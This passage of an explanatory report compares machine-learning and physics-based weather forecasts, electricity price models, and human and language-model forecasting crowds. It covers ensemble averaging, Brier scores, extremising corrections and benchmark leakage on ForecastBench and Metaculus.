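The evidence on wind forecasts is conflicting. ECMWF's advisory committee noted in October 2025 that AIFS led for 10 m wind, especially over Europe, with larger benefits over flat land. Kocsis and Baran found the opposite at 9,246 stations worldwide between September and November 2025, with the learned ensemble's CRPS about 4% higher (worse) at every lead time from one to 15 days. They suggest that the ensemble's coarser grid may be part of the reason.

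A simple statistical correction removed most of the difference between the physics-based and machine-learning ensembles. For each station and lead time, Kocsis and Baran fitted a normal distribution cut off at zero, whose centre and spread depended on the ensemble's mean and variance. They estimated the correction's four parameters from the previous 60 days. Before the correction, both ensembles scored worse than a forecast made from the station's last 50 wind measurements. After it, the physics-based ensemble was significantly better than the machine-learning one only for the first four days and on day 15. For wind at a particular station, correcting for local conditions mattered more than choosing between physics and machine learning.

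Machine-learning forecasts beyond two weeks are at an earlier stage. ECMWF now produces experimental ones up to six weeks ahead, as Snell (2026) describes in *AIFS-SUBS*.

### The US models and the hurricane record

NOAA built its learned model by training Google DeepMind's GraphCast further on NOAA's own data. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, report that one 16-day forecast needs about 0.3% of the computing that the physics model uses. The learned ensemble's gain in accuracy is less clear. In October 2025, Wang, Cui and colleagues called the learned ensemble comparable to the physics-based one. Two months later insideHPC reported that it extended forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours, and NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports an extra day.

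To forecast hurricane tracks, the US National Hurricane Center's forecasters consult many models, along with consensus forecasts that combine them. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that from 2023 to 2025 the leading consensus forecasts for Atlantic tracks were about as accurate as the official ones. The best individual model was about 5% less skilful.

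In 2025 the mean of Google DeepMind's learned ensemble did better than the consensus forecasts. In the Atlantic it slightly beat the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and the official forecast beat the main consensus forecasts. In the eastern Pacific the ensemble mean beat both the official forecast and every consensus forecast from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The comparison left out the first few storms in each ocean because the model was not yet available.

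DeepMind's model kept its lead in a second season. Lowry (2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*) cites figures up to September in which it had the most accurate track forecasts in the Atlantic and Pacific. In October it correctly placed Hurricane Isaias's landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Two seasons of live forecasts are good evidence that a learned model can beat a strong consensus, though one storm is weak evidence on its own. The winning forecast was itself an average of the learned ensemble's members.

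### Extreme weather

A model can score well on average and still forecast rare events poorly. AIFS and NOAA's learned model both forecast cyclone tracks better than their physics-based counterparts but forecast intensity less accurately. AIFS tends to underestimate storm strength. DeepMind's learned model, however, was the best model for Atlantic cyclone intensity in 2025 and about as accurate as the official forecast.

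Lang and Magnusson compare the two European ensembles on two extreme events from April 2025. Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of precipitation in a day to the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early warning of a possible extreme but forecast too little precipitation, and the learned ensemble underestimated it more, probably because its grid is coarser. During a heatwave in France at the end of the month, the learned ensemble was closer to the observed temperatures, while IFS was too cool even a day ahead. ECMWF gives a similar summary in its slides, where it writes that AIFS captures extremes but misses the size of some types.

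Averaging also weakens extremes, whatever kind of model produced the forecasts. *TaiJi* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026) examined rainfall of at least 30 mm in six hours in 2020. Such events made up 0.06% of the data but 3.1% of all precipitation. The machine-learning and physics-based forecasts all predicted them too rarely, and beyond 12 hours the mean of the physics-based ensemble was among the worst. Its members may have predicted heavy rain in different places, which averaging would weaken.

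### Learned models still depend on physics

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather, called an analysis. ECMWF makes one by combining new observations with a recent short-range forecast from its physics model. AIFS, its machine-learning model, starts from that analysis, and the reanalysis it was trained on came from an earlier version of the same physics model. Machine learning has therefore replaced only the forecasting step.

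This dependence can make forecasts worse when the physics model improves. When Clare and colleagues started the first version of AIFS from the analysis of the new 2026 physics system, its errors in 2 m temperature rose by up to 20%. Further training on data from the new system removed nearly all of this increase, although a small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic.

An earlier physics update caused AIFS to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, according to slides from ECMWF (2026). The network had learned to predict rain from soil moisture, although rain affects soil moisture more than soil moisture affects rain, and the update had changed the soil moisture in the analysis that AIFS takes as input. ECMWF corrected the input and retrained the model with less weight on soil moisture, which also improved its scores slightly. A physics model is less likely to fail in this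 way, because its equations specify how soil moisture affects rain.

ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learns only from observations by satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other instruments, and needs no separate analysis of the atmosphere's current state. It processes the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows, then makes a forecast. Since 2025 the team has connected it to live data, which have gaps and delays, and it can produce a forecast within minutes of new observations arriving.

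### Averages of learned and physical models

NOAA also runs a hybrid ensemble, which pools the 31 members of its physics-based ensemble with the 31 members of its learned one. This gives each system half the weight without estimating anything from past errors. Wang, Cui and colleagues report that the hybrid beat both ensembles on all the main atmospheric variables. However, its hurricane intensity forecasts were worse than those of the physics-based ensemble alone, reflecting a known weakness of the learned ensemble.

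Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, looked for the source of such gains. They blended temperature forecasts for UK sites from AIFS, IFS and MOGREPS-UK, a detailed physics-based ensemble from Britain's Met Office, for November 2024 to January 2025. With weights $w_i$ that add up to one, the blend's score is

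$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{blend}}=\sum_i w_i\,\text{CRPS}_i-\sum_{i<j}w_iw_j\,C_{ij},$$

where $C_{ij}$ measures how far apart two forecast distributions are. This has the same form as the identity for squared error, with the members' mean score minus their disagreement.

At each lead time, the better model received 80% of the weight and the other received 20%. Blending MOGREPS-UK with AIFS, a learned model, beat both models at every lead time from one to five days. Two days ahead, disagreement between the models lowered the blend's error score by about 12%. Blending MOGREPS-UK with IFS, another physics model, gave an 11% reduction from disagreement and nearly the same overall accuracy. The learned model therefore helped because its forecasts were good and differed from those of MOGREPS-UK, and a second physics model helped almost as much.

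The blend of IFS and AIFS gained the least from disagreement between its models, about 9%. AIFS was trained on data that IFS had produced, so the two share some errors. But this blend was less accurate than the others mainly because it left out MOGREPS-UK, the best model for most of the period. The blend of all three models was the most accurate.

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues decided which model was better using the same months they used for testing, so a forecaster could not have set these weights in advance. An 80/20 split also multiplies the disagreement term by 0.16, compared with 0.25 for equal weights, so it gives up about a third of the benefit from disagreement in return for a better mean score.

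Learned weights are more likely to help in weather forecasting than in economic surveys, because one year of global forecasts supplies errors at tens of thousands of places. Wang, Li and Wang trained a network on 2018 forecasts to combine three learned models with two physics-based forecasts. Its weights depend on the current weather, the location and the lead time, and it adds a correction for errors that all the models share. On 2020 data, the network beat each of the five almost everywhere. Wang, Li and Wang did not report an equal-weight average for these global maps, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the learned weights.

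For cyclone tracks, a related network reduced the error of an equal-weight average of five models by about 10% at 36 hours and 6.7% at 96 hours. In the third of cases where the models disagreed most, the reduction at 36 hours was 17%. Some of the improvement came from correcting the models' shared bias rather than from weighting them differently. All five models moved storms too slowly, so no average of them could remove the delay. At 48 hours, the equal-weight average lagged the real storm by 42 km and the network's forecast lagged it by 21 km.

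Physics-based and machine-learning models can also be combined without averaging their forecasts. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) describes steering each physics run towards a machine-learning forecast at large scales, while the physics model computes the smaller details. Each run remains a realistic weather map, which an average of two maps may not be.

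### Day-ahead electricity prices

Many power markets hold a daily auction that sets a price for each hour of the next day. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) compares neural networks with LEAR, a linear regression that uses the LASSO penalty to select among many inputs. The table gives mean absolute error relative to a naive forecast, which repeats the price from the same hour a week earlier. The averages combine several versions of the same type of model.

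| Market | Best single LEAR | LEAR average | Best single network | Network average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool (Nordic and Baltic) | 0.472 | 0.420 | 0.415 | 0.403 |
| PJM (eastern US) | 0.489 | 0.476 | 0.467 | 0.439 |
| Belgium | 0.649 | 0.604 | 0.597 | 0.573 |
| France | 0.580 | 0.543 | 0.562 | 0.533 |
| Germany | 0.431 | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0.377 |

The networks had lower errors than the LEAR regressions in all five markets, by 3–12% for single models and 2–8% for averages. Averaging reduced LEAR's error by 3–11% and the networks' by 3–6%, about as much as switching from regression to a network did. The LEAR average matched the best single network in Germany, beat it in France and was at most 2% worse elsewhere. Someone who compared only one network with one regression would therefore have credited machine learning with a gain that averaging regressions could mostly provide.

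The ranking also depends on the error measure. On root mean squared error, the LEAR average beat the network average by 9% in France and 1% in Belgium, but the network average was 10% better in PJM. Percentage errors are almost useless here because prices can fall close to zero. In Germany, the network average was off by an average of only €3.44 per megawatt-hour, but its mean percentage error was 96%.

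According to *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2022), each test covered two years between 2015 and 2018, with the exact dates depending on the market. The tests included every season twice, but all ended before the European energy crisis of 2021–22, so they do not show which method adapts faster when gas prices multiply within months.

Electricity demand is steadier than prices, but complex networks do not always forecast it best either. In the long-horizon tests described earlier, a pooled linear model beat the transformers on hourly electricity use.

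### What favours machine learning in these problems

| Feature | Global weather | Day-ahead electricity prices |
|---|---|---|
| Dense data | Decades of maps, several a day | 24 prices a day in each market |
| Stable laws | The same physics everywhere | Fuel costs, power plants and rules change |
| Strong signal | Strong for days ahead | Clear daily and weekly patterns, but sudden spikes |
| Many related series | Over half a million grid cells | A few connected markets |
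| Informative inputs | The whole state of the atmosphere | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine |

Thirty-eight years of reanalysis at four maps a day contain about 55,000 examples of how the atmosphere changes, each covering the whole globe. Neighbouring grid cells and successive maps are similar, so the number of independent examples is much smaller, but still far larger than in 40 quarters of economic data. The same physical laws also apply in every cell, so a network can learn how cold fronts move from thousands of fronts over different continents and apply this to the next one.

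Electricity prices have dense data and informative inputs, which helps explain why both methods had errors 35–62% below the naive forecast's. The main difficulty is that the relationship between those inputs and prices changes over time. A cold, still evening may raise prices sharply in one year and much less after a new cable or power station opens, so older data can mislead a flexible model. There is also no large set of price series that follow the same rules, because each market has its own mix of plants and bidders. Bidders also respond to expected prices, whereas forecasts don't affect the weather.

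## Event probabilities from human crowds and language models

The question of whether a parliament will pass a particular law by 30 June has no series of past values, so forecasters can't use exponential smoothing to answer it. Instead, they estimate a probability from news, judgement and how often similar bills have passed. The simple average is then the mean of the probabilities that several people or language models give.

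### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a bill an 80% chance of passing scores $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$ if it passes and $(0.8-0)^2=0.64$ if it fails. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

If the true probability is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of

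$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero when the forecaster reports the true probability, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse. The second term depends only on the question. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.16 on events with an 80% chance, so scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare.

Since this is a squared error, the earlier guarantee for averages also holds for probabilities.

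### Human crowds and track records

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 with hundreds of geopolitical questions. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. It averaged their forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and then moved the average away from 50%. It also identified its most accurate volunteers, known as superforecasters.

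Choosing forecasters by their record can matter more than having many of them. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, cites recent analyses in which a crowd's mean or median was often only modestly better than a randomly selected forecaster. On ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares people with AI systems, superforecasters still led in October 2025 with a score of 0.081. The general public's median forecast ranked 22nd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tests by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

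Prediction markets weight opinions by how much people bet on them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared market prices with the median forecasts of 39 superforecasters on 57 questions from July 2024. The superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100 (lower is better). Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (November 2026) reported a similar gap, 0.086 against 0.101, on 16 races. One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters would lead either way. Good Judgment sells these forecasts. The superforecasters were also more confident than the market in several Democrats who won on the same night, so a single national swing could explain much of their lead.

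### Why the average is often too close to 50%

Suppose a bill has an even chance of passing, and three forecasters each learn a different fact that alone justifies raising the forecast to 70%. The average of their forecasts is also 70%, but someone who knew all three facts would be more confident.

A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. Starting from even odds, each fact multiplies the odds by 7/3, so three independent facts give odds of 343 to 27, or about 93%. Forecasters usually share some of their evidence, so a milder correction is safer. It raises the odds of the average forecast $\bar p$ to a power $a$:

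$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\left(\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}\right)^{a}.$$

Squaring the odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. Using a power of 1 leaves the average unchanged, and using a power of 3 assumes that the three forecasters' evidence is completely separate.

Some researchers average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, which gives more influence to forecasters who are nearly certain. Forecasts of 50% and 99% have a mean of 74.5%, but averaging their log-odds gives 91%. This method does not replace the correction, though, because three forecasts of 70% still average to 70%.

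### When the correction does harm

If all three forecasters reached 70% by reading the same poll, they share only one piece of evidence, and 70% is the right combined forecast. The table gives the expected Brier score in both cases.

| Forecast | Same evidence (true chance 70%) | Separate evidence (true chance 93%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, the plain average | 0.210 | 0.119 |
| 84%, odds squared | 0.231 | 0.074 |
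| 93%, odds cubed | 0.262 | 0.068 |

Squaring the odds turns an average forecast of 70% into about 84%. This helps if events with an average forecast of 70% happen more than about 77% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

The correction can also move the forecast in the wrong direction, because it assumes that forecasters started from 50%. Suppose nine in ten similar bills pass, and each of three forecasters has heard of a different obstacle that alone lowers the chance to 70%. If the obstacles are independent, the combined evidence puts the chance at about 14%, but squaring the odds would raise the forecast from 70% to 84%.

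Crowd forecasts may need no correction when the crowd has already pooled its evidence. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some important areas. If events priced at 70% already happen 70% of the time, raising the probability to 84% makes the forecast less accurate.

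A forecaster can also estimate the power $a$ from past questions. Platt scaling does this by fitting both $a$, which multiplies the log-odds, and a constant that is added to them. A fitted power below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, which helps when they are overconfident. In Metaculus's tests, Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of bots (automated forecasters) by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

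### Early and recent crowds of language models

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) took the median of forecasts from twelve language models on 31 yes-or-no questions in a live tournament. The median's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people, but 31 questions are too few to show that the two crowds were equally accurate. If their squared errors typically differed by 0.2 on a question, even an average difference of 0.07 could be due to chance. In a second experiment, two models became 17–28% more accurate after seeing the human median, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was even more accurate.

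Douven tested the same idea with 15 newer models and questions from Manifold, a play-money market. The models could not search the web. The table gives Brier scores on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. Douven trained the two learned combinations on 160 earlier questions.

| Combination | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
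| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Simple average | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The regression had a 23% lower error than the simple average, but it barely beat a constant forecast of 50%. The simple average was no better than chance at predicting which events would happen, so its error grew as it moved further from 50%. Averaging log-odds did worse than either the mean or the median, as expected with overconfident forecasters.

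Douven attributes the gain from learned weights to errors that differ between models. The regression gave larger weights to models with less correlated errors, whether or not those models were accurate, and nine of the 15 weights were negative. But part of the gain probably comes from avoiding extreme probabilities. A formula based on the difference between only two models scored 0.243, and it can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%. The regression beat the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on some of them.

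### Leakage from training data and search

A model tested on past questions may have learned the answers in training. In Douven's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended and 44% of the later ones. The average of five small models had a 36% higher error than the average of ten large ones on the original 208 questions, but only a 9% higher error on the 94 later questions. Telling models to pretend they don't know the outcome does not reliably fix this problem, according to a study cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*.

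Web search can leak answers as well. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives the example of a question posed on 1 July 2026 about UK growth figures due on 13 August. A search tool that returns an article from 14 August gives the answer away. Filtering by date does not always prevent this, because search engines can misdate pages and publishers can update old ones. Switching search off can make forecasts much worse. In one live test, the Brier score was 3.6 times as high without search.

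*AIA Forecaster* (2025) presents a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median (lower is better). Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, and knowing the answers to about 3% of the questions would be enough to produce the 0.003 gap. Another system scored 0.0934 against a human crowd's 0.0952, but only after its developers applied Platt scaling to the system's forecasts and not to the crowd's. Without scaling, the system scored 0.0999.

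### ForecastBench in 2026

ForecastBench avoids most of this leakage by using questions about events that have not happened yet. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and software generates the other half from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. Cassi's system, which combines several models, was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on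 market questions.

The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the two sides answered different questions. The benchmark adjusts for question difficulty, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) argues that the comparison is still partly an extrapolation. It adds that AI developers now know what kinds of data questions to expect, which the superforecasters did not. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

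On market questions, forecasters see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus tested 527 entries against the price on the due date, and 442 did significantly worse. After correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The due-date price is slightly harder to beat than the one forecasters saw, scoring 0.077 against 0.084.

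ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the market price. Dominus reports the results on the Brier Index, which is $100(1-\sqrt{B})$ for a Brier score of $B$. Higher is better, and constant forecasts of 50% score 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. A model can therefore score well on market questions mostly because it was given the human traders' forecast.

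### Live contests against expert forecasters

Metaculus compares a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of bots on questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. It hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros.

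| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the latest results, published on 1 December, the Pros' lead was far too small to distinguish from luck, but the top four individual forecasters were all Pros (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The spring result came from 99 questions and had a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37, so either side may have had a modest advantage.

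Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. On 20 August, before the summer round had finished, they held first place and five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, calls these tournaments closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests.

### What averaging still adds

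Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 bots in the spring 2026 contest. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more were clearly worse than small ones. The summer contest had the same pattern, with −0.26 for the top ten bots and −12.08 for all 274. Even a median becomes less accurate when weak forecasters make up much of the crowd.

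Metaculus chose the spring team using questions that the Pros did not answer, so the bots' performance on the test questions did not affect the selection. Like the subset averaging described earlier, this method weights the chosen bots equally and drops the rest.

Most bot makers already average their forecasts. In a survey after the autumn 2025 tournament, 86% of the prize winners said they combined several forecasts for each question. Several entrants said that running fewer forecasts to save money had backfired, but they gave no measurement of the loss. Repeated runs of one model share many of their errors, so some developers add a second model whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

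*AIA Forecaster* reports that, on questions from heavily traded markets, its system was less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. The system's forecasts must have contained some information that the price lacked. A bot that mostly copies the price would add little to such a combination.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI forecasters equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions, but less proven on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI progress has been hard for both to predict. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI did solve one, and averaging the human and AI forecasts would not have helped because both were 5%.
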